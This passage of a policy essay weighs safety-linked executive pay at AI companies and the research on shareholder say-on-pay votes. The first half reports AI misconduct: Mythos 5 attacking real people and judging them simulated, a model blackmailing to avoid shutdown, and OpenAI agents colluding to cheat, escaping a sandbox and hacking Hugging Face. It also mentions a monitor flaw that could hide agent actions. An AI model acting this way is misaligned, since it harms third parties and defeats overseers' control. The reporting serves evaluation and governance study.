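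Capability tests have a different weakness, which is that their results alone do not measure safety. A powerful model with good safeguards may be safer than a weaker one with none. Of the 12 company safety frameworks that METR compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), nine set thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. A model that crosses a threshold needs stronger safeguards. If executives earned more when their models stayed below a threshold, they would also have a reason to accept weak testing. Only seven of the 12 frameworks included an intention to draw out a model's full abilities during tests.

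### Models that recognise a test

Misbehaviour tests come closer to what a board wants to know, which is how a model will act when nobody is watching. But models can sometimes tell that they are being tested. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of noticing something artificial in about 13% of automated test scenarios. LiFO's *«Νομίζω ότι με δοκιμάζετε»* reports that models tend to follow their rules more strictly when they realise they are in a test, so the results can make a model look safer than it is. Research by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, also found that models may behave differently when they know about a test, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

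For its October 2026 report on the Mythos 5 incident, AISI researchers gave the model a summary of what it had done so far and let it continue. They repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the exercise, but the model attacked just as often. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, it agreed that attacking would be harmful and went ahead anyway, and its reasoning wrongly treated the targets as simulated. It never made the opposite mistake of treating simulated targets as real. A model that believes it is being tested can therefore behave worse as well as better, so a poor score is hard to interpret too.

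AISI also found that newer Claude models attacked less often and said more often that they were being tested. A board that had promised a bonus for a lower attack rate would have had to pay it without knowing how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary use.

The tests are still informative. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that, in Anthropic's own analysis, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the record, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. A gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance. But the figure covers only one situation, and a model could improve there without improving elsewhere.

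Whoever designs the scenarios has a lot of influence over the result. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers produced a widely reported case in which a model threatened to reveal a user's affair to avoid being shut down. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes how they had set out to produce blackmail and had closed off the model's other options one at a time. A report from AISI that year criticised many such tests for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions. Defenders of the tests reply that extreme cases show what a model is capable of. That is a good reason to run the tests but not to tie pay to their results, because a researcher whose chief executive wanted a low blackmail rate could leave the model's other options open.

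Rivals could run the tests instead. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models and published the results. A competitor has little reason to overstate how safe a rival's models are, although two companies that test each other every year might agree to be lenient. A larger problem is that the exercise covered only models already on the market.

### Rules, budgets and staff

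A board could reward executives for complying with the company's safety framework. This would be an activity measure, because a framework sets out steps a company must take before it releases a model. But all 12 frameworks METR compared allow the company to revise them.

In its first framework, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to define the fourth level of its safety scale by the time its models reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections without having fully defined the fourth level, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic replied that the 2023 version was outdated, that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels work, and that its current framework defines the abilities that would call for the fourth level. The detailed warning-sign tests in the original promise were still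 missing. An executive whose bonus depended on compliance would still have received all of it, because the company had changed the rule before it applied.

A committee could prevent this by scoring each year's performance against the framework in force on January 1, or by requiring an outsider to approve any loosening. California's Senate Bill 53 already requires large AI developers to publish a framework and comply with it, so a penalty for breaches would fit better than a bonus for compliance, which would partly pay executives for obeying the law.

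Spending and staff numbers are easy to count, but they measure effort rather than results. Microsoft's directors relied partly on a staffing figure when they scored Satya Nadella on security. A company could meet a spending target by moving existing security or customer-support teams into the safety budget, or by spending heavily on the wrong work. The three outside investigators who studied OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face used about $400,000 of free computing credit, and their work would have counted for almost nothing toward a spending target.

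### Scoring the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws, and some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another used a shared message board, mostly to look for ways to cheat. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

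The hypothetical chief executive described earlier has a target bonus of $1.5 million, including $150,000 for safety. Suppose the directors expect 50 incidents a year and move the score by two percentage points for each incident above or below that number.

California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 over its safeguards. According to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but had told investigators of more than 80, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports. No court has tested these allegations, and OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Treating both figures as one year's count, the bonus formula would give:

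| Incidents counted | Safety score | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 146% | $219,000 |
| 80 | 40% | $60,000 |

The executive would earn $159,000 more on the public count, or $3,000 for each incident left out. Nothing in the reporting suggests that anyone at OpenAI withheld incidents to earn a bonus, but the formula would have added a reason to do so.

The attack on Hugging Face would have cost the executive $3,000, the same as the most minor incident on the list. Transocean's injury rate also failed to account for severity. The directors could weight incidents by severity, but they would then have to decide how many minor escapes equal one break-in at another company.

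A gate that cancelled the whole bonus after any break-in at an outside organisation would better reflect the seriousness of the incident, because the executive would lose $1.5 million at target. A penalty for releasing an unsafe model would not have applied. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that the company never intended to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. A rule about dangerous decisions would therefore have to cover internal testing as well as releases.

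A gate also gives executives more reason to keep incidents quiet. OpenAI could not have hidden this break-in for long, because Hugging Face disclosed it first, on July 16. The earlier warnings were easier to keep quiet because they arose inside OpenAI's own systems. Agents were already leaving notes for one another during training in May, and by the end of that month they had found a way onto the internet, according to Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*. OpenAI rebuilt the compromised software server in early July, but within days the agents found another way to use it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Outsiders most needed to hear about these earlier incidents, yet California's law on advanced AI did not require OpenAI to report even the attack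 itself, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

Suppose an executive learns of a serious incident that no outsider has noticed. Reporting it will cost them the $1.5 million bonus. If they hide it and somebody finds out, the company will take back $10 million. Financially, they gain by staying silent whenever the chance of discovery is below 15%, because 0.15 × $10 million = $1.5 million. If discovery only cancels the same bonus, staying silent can never leave them worse off than reporting.

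A board could reduce this temptation by forgiving incidents that the company reports promptly and punishing concealment heavily. It could also pay executives for responding well to incidents. According to California's complaint, an agent escaped during a training run on September 20, and OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. Cutting that delay would be an improvement, and a company can measure it to the minute. Executives could still leave slow responses off the list of incidents, so someone outside the company would have to check that the list was complete.

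### Outside evaluators as scorekeepers

Supporters of safety-linked pay could propose METR to score executives on safety. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors. METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices. Anthropic cannot veto them but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticise in public, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic also says evaluators should own no shares in the company and not depend on it financially. Few members of a compensation committee could match METR's expertise, and its staff gain nothing from a high score.

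OpenAI followed in November with four outside assessors (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) on stricter terms. Apollo can speak only to employees OpenAI has approved, although it may suggest others. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, as Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo may report any refusal to confirm information. OpenAI has agreed not to demand redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable.

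Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI answered that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Outsiders given access to an AI company's systems can find safety problems. In a trial that ended in August, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, discovered several new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its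 working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. Shareholders would have had little information for checking a safety bonus.

These arrangements leave executives with three ways to influence a score. They can choose the evaluator, as Anthropic and OpenAI both do. They can limit what the evaluator examines. OpenAI restricted the Hugging Face investigation to June 26 through July 13, which left out the warnings in May and the later break-in to its own research systems. They can also decide whether to invite the evaluator back. OpenAI has accepted independent assessment of its safety controls under an agreement with the White House, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, so stopping altogether would be awkward, but it could still replace a critical evaluator with a more lenient one.

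Evaluators already feel this pressure. Wijk and colleagues wrote that they were aware they might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this affected some of what they wrote and redacted, though they stood by their conclusions. The pressure would presumably grow if a harsh finding also cost the chief executive millions of dollars. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague, but some staff might become more guarded if an answer could cut their boss's pay.

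Evaluators also have trouble keeping up with the volume of material. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI agents to read more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 very long transcripts. One of the tools was GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the hacking. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the evaluators didn't notice it lying to them but were not confident that they would have caught a lie.

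A further problem is that a safety review may not produce a score that a committee could use in a bonus formula. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) later reviewed the company's argument about the risks of automating AI research. Both reviews assess whether Anthropic's reasoning supports its conclusions, and neither gives a score. Demanding one would probably make the reviews worse, because a single number leaves out the reasons.

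Evaluators would be more useful for answering narrow factual questions, such as whether the company ran every test that its framework required before it trained or released the model, whether its list of incidents was complete, and whether it fixed the weaknesses that the last review found. Executives could do little to influence the answers except improve their conduct or restrict the evaluator's access, and METR could report a restriction. The independent directors would have to appoint the evaluator for a fixed term, so that the people whose pay was at stake could not dismiss it. Anthropic's terms with METR are closer to this arrangement than OpenAI's with Apollo, but neither company has said that an evaluator's findings will affect anyone's pay.

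### Half a cent a share

Anthropic sold shares at $83 each in a listing that Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) describes as the largest on record. The shares began trading on November 19, 2026. They fell as low as $73.85 on November 25, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*, and closed at $126.00 on December 4.

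The amended prospectus lists 245,259,100 shares for Dario Amodei as of September 30, according to Financial Express. That figure includes some options, restricted stock units and shares that he may vote under proxies, so his own holding may be somewhat smaller. The shares were worth $20.4 billion at the listing price and $30.9 billion at $126. WOKV's *Who is Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic?* reports that each founder planned to sell about $250 million of shares in the listing, which would barely change the calculation.

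Suppose Anthropic offered him a safety bonus equal to his whole salary of $1.38 million. The share-price move worth the same amount to him is:

$1.38 million ÷ 245.3 million shares = $0.0056, or about half a cent

He has pledged 80% of his shares to charity. If he cares only about the remaining 49.1 million, the figure rises to 2.8 cents. The true figure is probably between the two, because someone who wants to give money to charity still has a reason to want more to give.

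A bonus equal to Amodei's salary would be generous by current standards. If Anthropic copied Microsoft's formula, with a target bonus of three times salary and a 10% weight on security, the security portion of his bonus would be $414,000 at target. A move of less than a fifth of a cent would match that amount.

The comparison matters only when safety conflicts with a higher share price. Suppose he expected a delay for safety reasons to lower the price by 1%, or $1.26. He would lose $309 million on all his shares, or $62 million on those he has not pledged. To offset even the smaller loss, a cash bonus would have to be 45 times his salary.

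A safety condition could put more money at stake if it applied to stock awards instead of a bonus. The 2.9 million restricted stock units that Amodei received in 2026 were worth about $367 million at $126 a share. If the company had made all of them depend on a safety finding, losing them would have cost him as much as a $1.50 (1.2%) fall in the share price. (The pledge does not affect this comparison if it also covers the new units.) That incentive is hundreds of times larger than a bonus on Microsoft's model, but it would still not outweigh the gain if he expected going ahead to raise the share price by 2%.

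The problem is smaller for hired executives, but it remains. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, sold 830,000 shares for $75.2 million on November 27, about 104 times his reported pay for 2025. He still directly owned 2,016,100 shares, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Climb 4.1%*. A 36-cent move in the share price would change the value of those shares by as much as a bonus equal to his 2025 pay of $720,250, before counting any options he still holds. That move is 64 times the figure for Amodei but less than 0.3% of the share price.

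### Whether money is the motive

These calculations all rest on the assumption that more money would change what a leader does. Amodei's unpledged shares alone are worth about $6 billion, so he might not notice another $1.38 million. He might not care much about losing $62 million because of a delay, either. If so, a safety bonus is too small to matter, but the incentive it was meant to counter is also weaker than it looks.

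Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate hearing in May 2023 that he had no equity in the company. OpenAI does not publish its leaders' holdings, so outsiders cannot easily confirm whether he has received a stake since. If he still had none in 2026, OpenAI missed the warnings before the Hugging Face break-in under a chief executive who had no shares in it to protect. Ambition, rivalry or a belief that his company should be the one to build advanced AI could each have pushed him to move fast without any financial reward. Still, investors and employees with large holdings may press for speed even if the chief executive owns no shares.

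Leaders also slow down without any known payment for doing so. According to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up*, Amodei announced on November 30, 2026, that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to strengthen security and alignment. No published term of his pay rewarded him for the delay. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that he had argued in September that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster, if developers used the time well.

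The delay did not obviously cost Amodei anything. Anthropic's shares rose from $91.88 to $106.45 that day, adding about $3.6 billion to the value of the shares listed for him. Investors took the announcement as a sign of strength, according to *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), but they also learned that Anthropic would join major stock indexes, and an analyst forecast continued strong growth. Nobody can tell from one day's trading whether the delay raised the price or held it back. A reputation for caution may help Anthropic win customers, in which case he had both moral and financial reasons to delay. A delay that investors plainly disliked would be a harder test. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that Amodei said on the day of the listing that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure", but it had been public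 for only 11 days when he announced the delay.

OpenAI, too, paused work on its Astra model after the model passed a "critical threshold" in hacking ability, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the "Critical" level, so a rule written in advance may explain the pause better than anyone's pay does.

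A safety bonus would probably influence a billionaire founder mainly through embarrassment, since a published score of zero could hurt more than losing the money. But a board could get most of that effect by publishing the evaluator's findings without a bonus. Pay is more likely to influence hired executives, who have less wealth and less power over the board, provided the company puts a substantial part of their stock at risk.

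## Whether advisory votes change pay or only its disclosure

Advisory votes change executive pay, though their effect on its form and on the terms of executives' contracts is clearer than their effect on the total amount. Boards often make these changes before the vote, which helps explain why shareholders approve nearly every package. Most of the changes are meant to tie pay more closely to company performance, so they would not by themselves make an AI company's leaders more careful about harm to people outside the company.

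Shareholders almost always approve executives' pay. Sceptics think the votes mainly lead companies to write longer explanations and meet investors more often, while paying much as they did before. Defenders think directors moderate pay in advance because they fear a low vote. If so, approval is common because boards have already removed what shareholders would have rejected.

### How rarely shareholders reject pay

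In the 2025 season, only 1.2% of companies in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500 indexes lost the vote, according to figures from the pay consultancy Semler Brossy reported by EIN Presswire. Low support is more common than defeat. In *Shareholder Voice and Executive Compensation*, Barry (2023) studied votes at S&P 1500 companies from 2011 to 2020 and found that support averaged about 91%. It fell below 70% in 6.8% of votes and below 50% in 1.8%.

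A high pass rate is consistent with both views. If few drivers get speeding tickets after the police install a camera, the camera may be useless, or drivers may have slowed down. Shareholders may also approve pay that they think is too high. In a survey of British institutional investors that Barry cites, more than 75% thought their chief executives earned too much. But investors said they were reluctant to vote pay down because they did not like to oppose a board on a prominent policy, and because low support would commit them to repeated meetings about pay.

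To find out what the votes do, researchers have to compare pay with and without them.

### Britain's first votes

Britain introduced the first mandatory say-on-pay vote in 2002, partly in response to anger over "rewards for failure", such as large payoffs for executives who had done badly. Ferri and Maber's *Say on Pay Votes and CEO Compensation* examined about 600 British companies from 2000 to 2005 and found no change in the level or growth of chief executives' pay after allowing for company size, performance and other influences.

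However, pay became more sensitive to poor performance. Before the law, a company that fell further behind its industry in profits or share returns did not pay its chief executive noticeably less, but afterwards it did. The change was largest where many shareholders had opposed the pay report and where pay had been unusually high for the company's size and results. Ferri and Maber found no similar change at companies on the Alternative Investment Market, a part of the London Stock Exchange that the law exempted. This suggests that the law caused the change, although exempt companies also follow lighter rules in other respects.

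Ferri and Maber also read the pay reports of the 30 companies that met the most opposition in the first year. Twelve had notice periods longer than a year, usually two, and after the vote ten of those cut them to one year. For a chief executive on £1 million a year, a cut from two years to one would reduce the payment on dismissal from about £2 million to £1 million. Twelve companies allowed "retesting", which gave executives extra years to hit a target they had missed, and six ended or shortened it. Six companies set tougher targets for share awards.

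At the 65 companies where more than 20% of votes in 2003 were abstentions or against the report, the average share of such votes fell from 30.6% to 11.6% a year later.

Many companies that met little opposition had made changes before the vote. Ferri and Göx's 2018 review of research on these votes, *Executive Compensation, Corporate Governance, and Say on Pay*, reports that 70% of the low-opposition companies in Ferri and Maber's sample shortened their notice periods in the year before the first vote. These companies then passed comfortably, so judging by their results alone, the vote would seem to have had no effect.

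Conyon and Sadler (2010) were more sceptical about the same law in *Shareholder Voting and Directors' Remuneration Report Legislation*. They found that fewer than 10% of shareholders voted against pay reports or abstained, and that this percentage was falling. They also found little evidence that companies with high opposition later paid their chief executives less or gave them a larger part of their pay in shares.

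The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because neither found an effect on the level of pay. Conyon and Sadler's measures would also not detect a shorter notice period, which costs an executive money only if the company dismisses them. Comparing companies with high and low opposition would not reveal changes that both groups made.

### Laws in 38 countries

*Say on pay laws, executive compensation, pay slice, and firm valuation* (Correa and Lel, 2016) provides the broadest evidence of restraint. It covers about 90,000 yearly observations of companies in 38 countries from 2001 to 2012, 11 of which adopted say-on-pay laws during that time. After a country adopted such a law, its chief executives' pay grew more slowly and became more sensitive to performance. Chief executives also received a smaller share of what companies paid their top managers.

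Lel says in UGA's *Say-on-pay laws are doing their job* that the laws reduced chief executives' pay by about 7% on average and made it 5% more sensitive to performance. Pay kept rising in these countries, as Ferri and Göx point out, so the 7% is best read as the gap between actual pay and what companies would have paid without the laws.

The changes appeared mainly at companies with unusually high pay, strong shareholder opposition, long-serving chief executives or less independent boards. A vote should matter most at such companies, which makes it more likely that the laws caused the changes. But governments often reform several parts of company law together, and Correa and Lel could control for only some of the other reforms.

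### Conflicting results in the United States

Total pay in the United States shows little sign of restraint. According to Shareholder Forum's *Is Say on Pay All* (2017), chief executives' pay kept rising for several years after the Dodd-Frank Act, fell in 2015 and reached a record in 2016. It might have risen faster without advisory votes, so researchers have looked for comparisons that could isolate the votes' effect.

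*Does Shareholder Scrutiny Affect Executive Compensation?* (Kronlund and Sandy, 2014) looks at companies that did not hold a vote on pay every year, and compares each company's pay in years with and without a vote. In vote years, companies paid lower salaries but gave more in stock, pensions and deferred pay, and total pay was higher. Kronlund and Sandy concluded that companies were mainly improving the "optics" of pay.

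That is the best evidence for the sceptics, but it covers companies that don't vote on pay every year, which are unusual. When large and medium-sized US companies asked shareholders in 2011 how often to vote, annual votes won the most support at 90% of them. The method also misses lasting changes. If a company permanently gave up a generous severance payment to get through one vote, its vote years and other years would look the same.

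US regulators gave companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares a two-year exemption from advisory votes on pay. In *The Effect of the Say-on-Pay Vote in the United States*, Iliev and Vitanova compared companies just above and below that limit and found that the vote raised both chief executives' pay and the part of it linked to performance. Ferri and Göx put the relative increase in pay at 23% in the first year. Iliev and Vitanova suggest that executives wanted more money because the votes made their jobs less secure, but did not check whether more executives lost their jobs. Companies this small may also have had little excess pay to cut.

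*The Impact of Say-on-Pay on Executive Compensation* (2013) covers pay for 2010, which companies could adjust before the first mandatory votes in 2011. Companies subject to the vote reduced pay and tied more of it to performance, and those that had previously overpaid made larger cuts. The companies that cut pay in advance then faced less opposition in the votes. Defenders of the votes would predict these results, but they cover only one year.

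Before advisory votes on pay ("say on pay") became compulsory, activists put forward shareholder proposals asking companies to adopt them. *Say Pays! Shareholder Voice and Firm Performance* (Cuñat, Giné and Guadalupe, 2016) studied 250 such proposals from 2006 to 2010. A company where 51% supported the proposal is probably much like one where 49% did, except that it is more likely to adopt say on pay. Later differences between companies where the proposal narrowly passed and those where it narrowly failed therefore probably result from its passing.

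On the day of the meeting, shares in companies where the proposal narrowly passed did 1.8% to 2.7% better than shares in companies where it narrowly failed. Because a narrow win made adoption more likely but didn't guarantee it, Cuñat and colleagues estimate the full value of having the vote at about 5% of a company's value. They found no systematic change in the level or structure of pay, but profitability and efficiency improved. They suggest that shareholders use the vote to express confidence in management, and that managers work harder to keep that confidence.

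Ferri and Göx question why a say-on-pay vote would add much pressure when shareholders can already vote against directors. The targeted companies also did not have unusually high pay, so the absence of cuts is less surprising. If Cuñat and colleagues are right, though, a vote could influence how a chief executive runs the company without changing the pay package. At an AI company, the executive would then have more reason to pursue whatever shareholders wanted, whether or not that included safety.

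### What companies changed, and for whom

Total pay leaves out many of the terms investors object to. Ferri and Göx describe two American studies that instead tracked the changes companies announced.

Ertimur, Ferri and Oesch (2013) examined the first season of mandatory votes, in 2011. A negative recommendation from ISS was associated with about 25 percentage points more opposition. More than 55% of the companies that faced significant opposition made material changes to pay within a year, usually after talking to their large investors. They added performance conditions to share awards, set tougher targets, cut perks, stopped paying executives' tax bills on certain benefits and removed disputed terms from severance contracts. Support rose at the next vote. The companies' share prices did not react noticeably to the changes, so shareholders may have approved of the changes without expecting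 them to add much value.

Larcker, McCall and Ormazabal (2015) found that, in the year before the first advisory vote, some Russell 3000 companies changed pay in ways that seemed designed to avoid a negative recommendation from proxy advisers. These companies' share prices fell by an average of 0.44% relative to their expected level, or $44 million for a company worth $10 billion. Other changes to pay produced no significant reaction. Boards evidently respond to the threat of low shareholder support, but investors may believe that proxy advisers' preferences do not suit every company.

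Companies can also change the form of pay without making it more demanding. Pawliczek (2018), in *Say-on-Pay Voting and CEO Compensation Structure*, found that at S&P 1500 companies, a 20% increase in shareholder opposition to pay was associated with a 3.9% increase in performance shares and a 2.3% decrease in options the following year. But salary became a larger part of the package and share-based pay a smaller part, contrary to what investors said they wanted.

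Pawliczek suggests several reasons for this. Some boards may have been trying to control total pay. Others may have wanted to appear responsive without changing much. For example, a company could replace $5 million of options with performance shares that had an expected payout of $5 million and an easy target.

### A model of the threat

Barry tried to measure how much the threat of a low vote affects pay. In his model, a board and its shareholders start each year with the same estimate of the chief executive's ability. The directors then privately learn more about that ability and set the executive's pay. Higher pay produces more effort, but each extra dollar adds less effort than the one before. The company's results depend on effort, ability and luck. Finally, shareholders see the pay and the results, receive some private information and vote. They are more likely to reject pay when it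 is high, and less likely to reject a given amount when results are good.

In a simplified form, directors choose the pay that gives them the highest value of:

Company income after pay + (bias × chief executive's pay) − (cost of a low vote × chance of a low vote) − cost of cutting pay

The bias is the extra weight directors give to each dollar the executive receives. The last term reflects how rarely companies cut an executive's pay.

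Suppose the directors are considering a $2 million raise that would lead the executive to produce another $1 million for the company. Shareholders would lose $1 million. If the bias is 0.6, the directors value the executive's gain at $1.2 million, so they see a net benefit of $0.2 million and want to give the raise. Now suppose the raise would increase the chance of a low vote from 5% to 8%, and the directors dislike a low vote as much as a $10 million loss. The raise then has an added expected cost of 0.03 × $10 million = $0.3 million, which exceeds the $0.2 million benefit, so the directors drop it.

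Dropping the raise increased the package's chance of avoiding a low vote from 92% to 95%, a difference that would be hard to notice from voting results alone.

Nobody can observe the directors' bias or their dislike of a low vote, so Barry searched for the values that made his simulated companies most like the real S&P 1500 companies. He matched, among other things, how much pay varied and how often support fell below 70%. He also used the fact that unusually many votes end with slightly less than 30% or 50% opposed. Directors may be holding pay just below the level that would push opposition past those thresholds, or large shareholders may be avoiding a close defeat for the board.

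In the 2023 draft, directors behaved as if a low vote would cost them 2.06% of the company's value. Shareholders behaved as if it would cost them 0.76% of their holdings, so they approved some packages they disliked. To estimate the vote's effect, Barry set the directors' cost to zero, which is equivalent to removing the vote. According to his later article on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the vote lowers chief executives' total pay by about 6.6% and raises company value by 2.4% on average.

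The draft had given 4.4% for pay and 4.6% for value. The effects have the same direction in both versions, but the estimated gain in value fell by almost half after the draft, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

The result depends on several assumptions, including that directors pay executives more than is good for shareholders. Barry acknowledges that he cannot tell from his method whether high pay comes from the executive's influence over the board or from bargaining power, such as an offer from a rival. If rivals would hire the executive away, the company could lose a good leader by paying less, and the model's estimate of the vote's benefit would be too high.

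The estimated costs also depend on one another. When Barry removed the shareholders' cost, the model produced low votes only 4.6% of the time, compared with 7% in reality, and the estimated bias fell from 0.61 to 0.09. Anyone who doubts that shareholders find a low vote costly therefore has reason to doubt the other estimates. The model does reproduce some patterns that Barry did not use to fit it, including how pay changes after votes with different levels of opposition.

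The model's most important limit for safety-linked pay is that it treats pay as a single amount, without separating salary from performance pay. It therefore cannot show whether the threat of a low vote changes what executives must do to earn their money. The model's shareholders also care only about the company's income, so they would reject a package for being too large but never for rewarding a dangerous release.

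### Why a binding vote may do worse

In Barry's model, making the vote binding rather than advisory weakens its effect, so pay rises and company value falls. If shareholders reject a pay package in a binding vote, the chief executive receives the same pay as in the previous year. That pay is based on old information, which is a problem when the board has just learned something important, as it often does early in an executive's tenure. Shareholders therefore hesitate to use the vote, and directors have less to fear from it.

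This result depends on what happens after shareholders reject a pay proposal. If the board had to offer a revised one within a month, shareholders would risk less by voting no, and a binding vote might work better.

Switzerland's experience supports some of Barry's caution, but for a different reason. In 2013, Swiss voters approved binding shareholder votes on the amounts companies pay their executives. Shareholders could then promise a bonus and refuse to pay it after the executive had earned it. An executive who expected this would have less reason to make the effort. Wagner and Wenk (2024) studied how share prices reacted and found that binding votes, especially those held after the year's work, can bring managers' interests closer to shareholders' but also have drawbacks. Ferri and Göx report that more than 98% of Swiss companies chose to hold at least some of their votes in advance,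 which the law allowed.

Correa and Lel's international evidence also suggests that advisory votes have some effect on pay. In an earlier version of their study, *Say on Pay Laws, Executive Compensation, CEO Pay Slice, and Firm Value* (2013), advisory laws influenced several aspects of chief executives' pay, while laws they classed as mandatory affected only its growth.

Britain added a binding vote on future pay policy in 2013 and kept its advisory vote on the previous year's pay. Early evidence that Ferri and Göx describe suggests that the level of pay drives both votes, and that specific features of the policy have little influence on the binding one. The binding vote may therefore be a weaker opportunity to ask for a safety measure than it seems, even though shareholders hold it before the company pays the money.

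### How far "disclosure, not structure" is true

The table sorts the main findings by what changed. A dash marks a subject outside the findings described above.

| Study | Level of pay | Structure of pay | Contract terms | Disclosure and contact with investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferri and Maber, Britain | No change | More sensitive to poor performance | Shorter notice periods, less retesting | More consultation |
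| Conyon and Sadler, Britain | Little evidence of cuts | Little evidence of more shares | – | – |
| Correa and Lel, 38 countries | About 7% lower | More sensitive to performance | – | – |
| Kronlund and Sandy, US | Higher in vote years | Less salary, more stock | – | – |
| Iliev and Vitanova, small US companies | Higher | More linked to performance | – | – |
| Cuñat and colleagues, US | No systematic change | No systematic change | – | – |
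| Ertimur and colleagues, US | – | More performance conditions, tougher targets | Fewer perks, less generous severance | More consultation |
| Pawliczek, US | – | Performance shares in place of options | – | – |
| Barry, US (model) | 4.4% lower in the 2023 draft, 6.6% lower in the later article | – | – | – |

Advisory votes change more than disclosure. The evidence is strongest for contract terms, because researchers could read the old and new terms, and companies often named the vote or their investors as the reason for the change. Most studies of pay structure also found some change, though they disagree about whether it strengthened executives' incentives. Sceptics have a stronger case on the level of pay, where the results range from a moderate cut to an increase.

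Researchers have measured disclosure less often, and more disclosure is not always better. Mangen and Magnan (2011) warn in *Say on Pay* that boards may manage what they disclose to win the vote. Pawliczek observes that even companies with extremely high support often explain at length how they have responded to shareholders, so a long explanation is weak evidence that anything has changed.

Ferri and Göx find it ironic that the US Congress adopted the votes as part of a reform meant to discourage excessive risk. The votes are designed to bring executives' interests closer to shareholders', which may itself encourage risks that are bad for society. In the earlier example of a $100 billion AI company, replacing $10 million of the leader's salary with shares would add $800,000 to the leader's expected gain from the dangerous release.

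Some of the changes could still help. A leader who gives up a generous severance payment has more to lose from a failure that the company survives. Shareholders can also vote on pay for reasons other than returns. Cohen and colleagues' research on ESG pay, described earlier, linked its adoption to pressure and voting by institutional investors. Shareholders can use the vote to demand safety if enough large investors join in and explain the demand to the board.

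### Whether votes make pay plans alike

Before the US votes began, critics predicted that investors would leave the analysis to proxy advisers, who would save money by applying the same standards to every company. Several findings suggest that something like this has happened. The changes that Larcker, McCall and Ormazabal studied moved companies towards the advisers' preferences. The companies that Pawliczek studied moved from options to performance shares, which had become more common across the S&P 1500 since the votes began. By 2016, about half of long-term awards at 500 of the largest US companies used the same measure, which compared the company's share returns with those of other companies.

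The shift was faster in Britain. Ferri and Maber cite figures showing that the share of executives with two-year notice periods fell from 32% in 2001 to 1% in 2004 at the 100 largest listed companies, and from 25% to 5% at the next 250.

A weak vote at one company can also affect pay at others, because boards commonly set pay by comparing it with pay at similar companies. *Compensation Benchmarking and The Peer Effects of Say on Pay* (Denis, Jochem and Rajamani, 2017) found that boards reduced their chief executives' pay after companies in their comparison group had weak votes. The cuts came mainly at companies with excess pay. This makes the votes' effect harder to measure, because a company whose own vote passed easily may be responding to a vote at another company.

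These findings show boards copying the same practices, but they do not prove that the votes caused pay plans in general to become more alike. Companies also share consultants, compete for the same executives and follow the same tax and accounting rules. British companies were already under pressure over notice periods before 2002.

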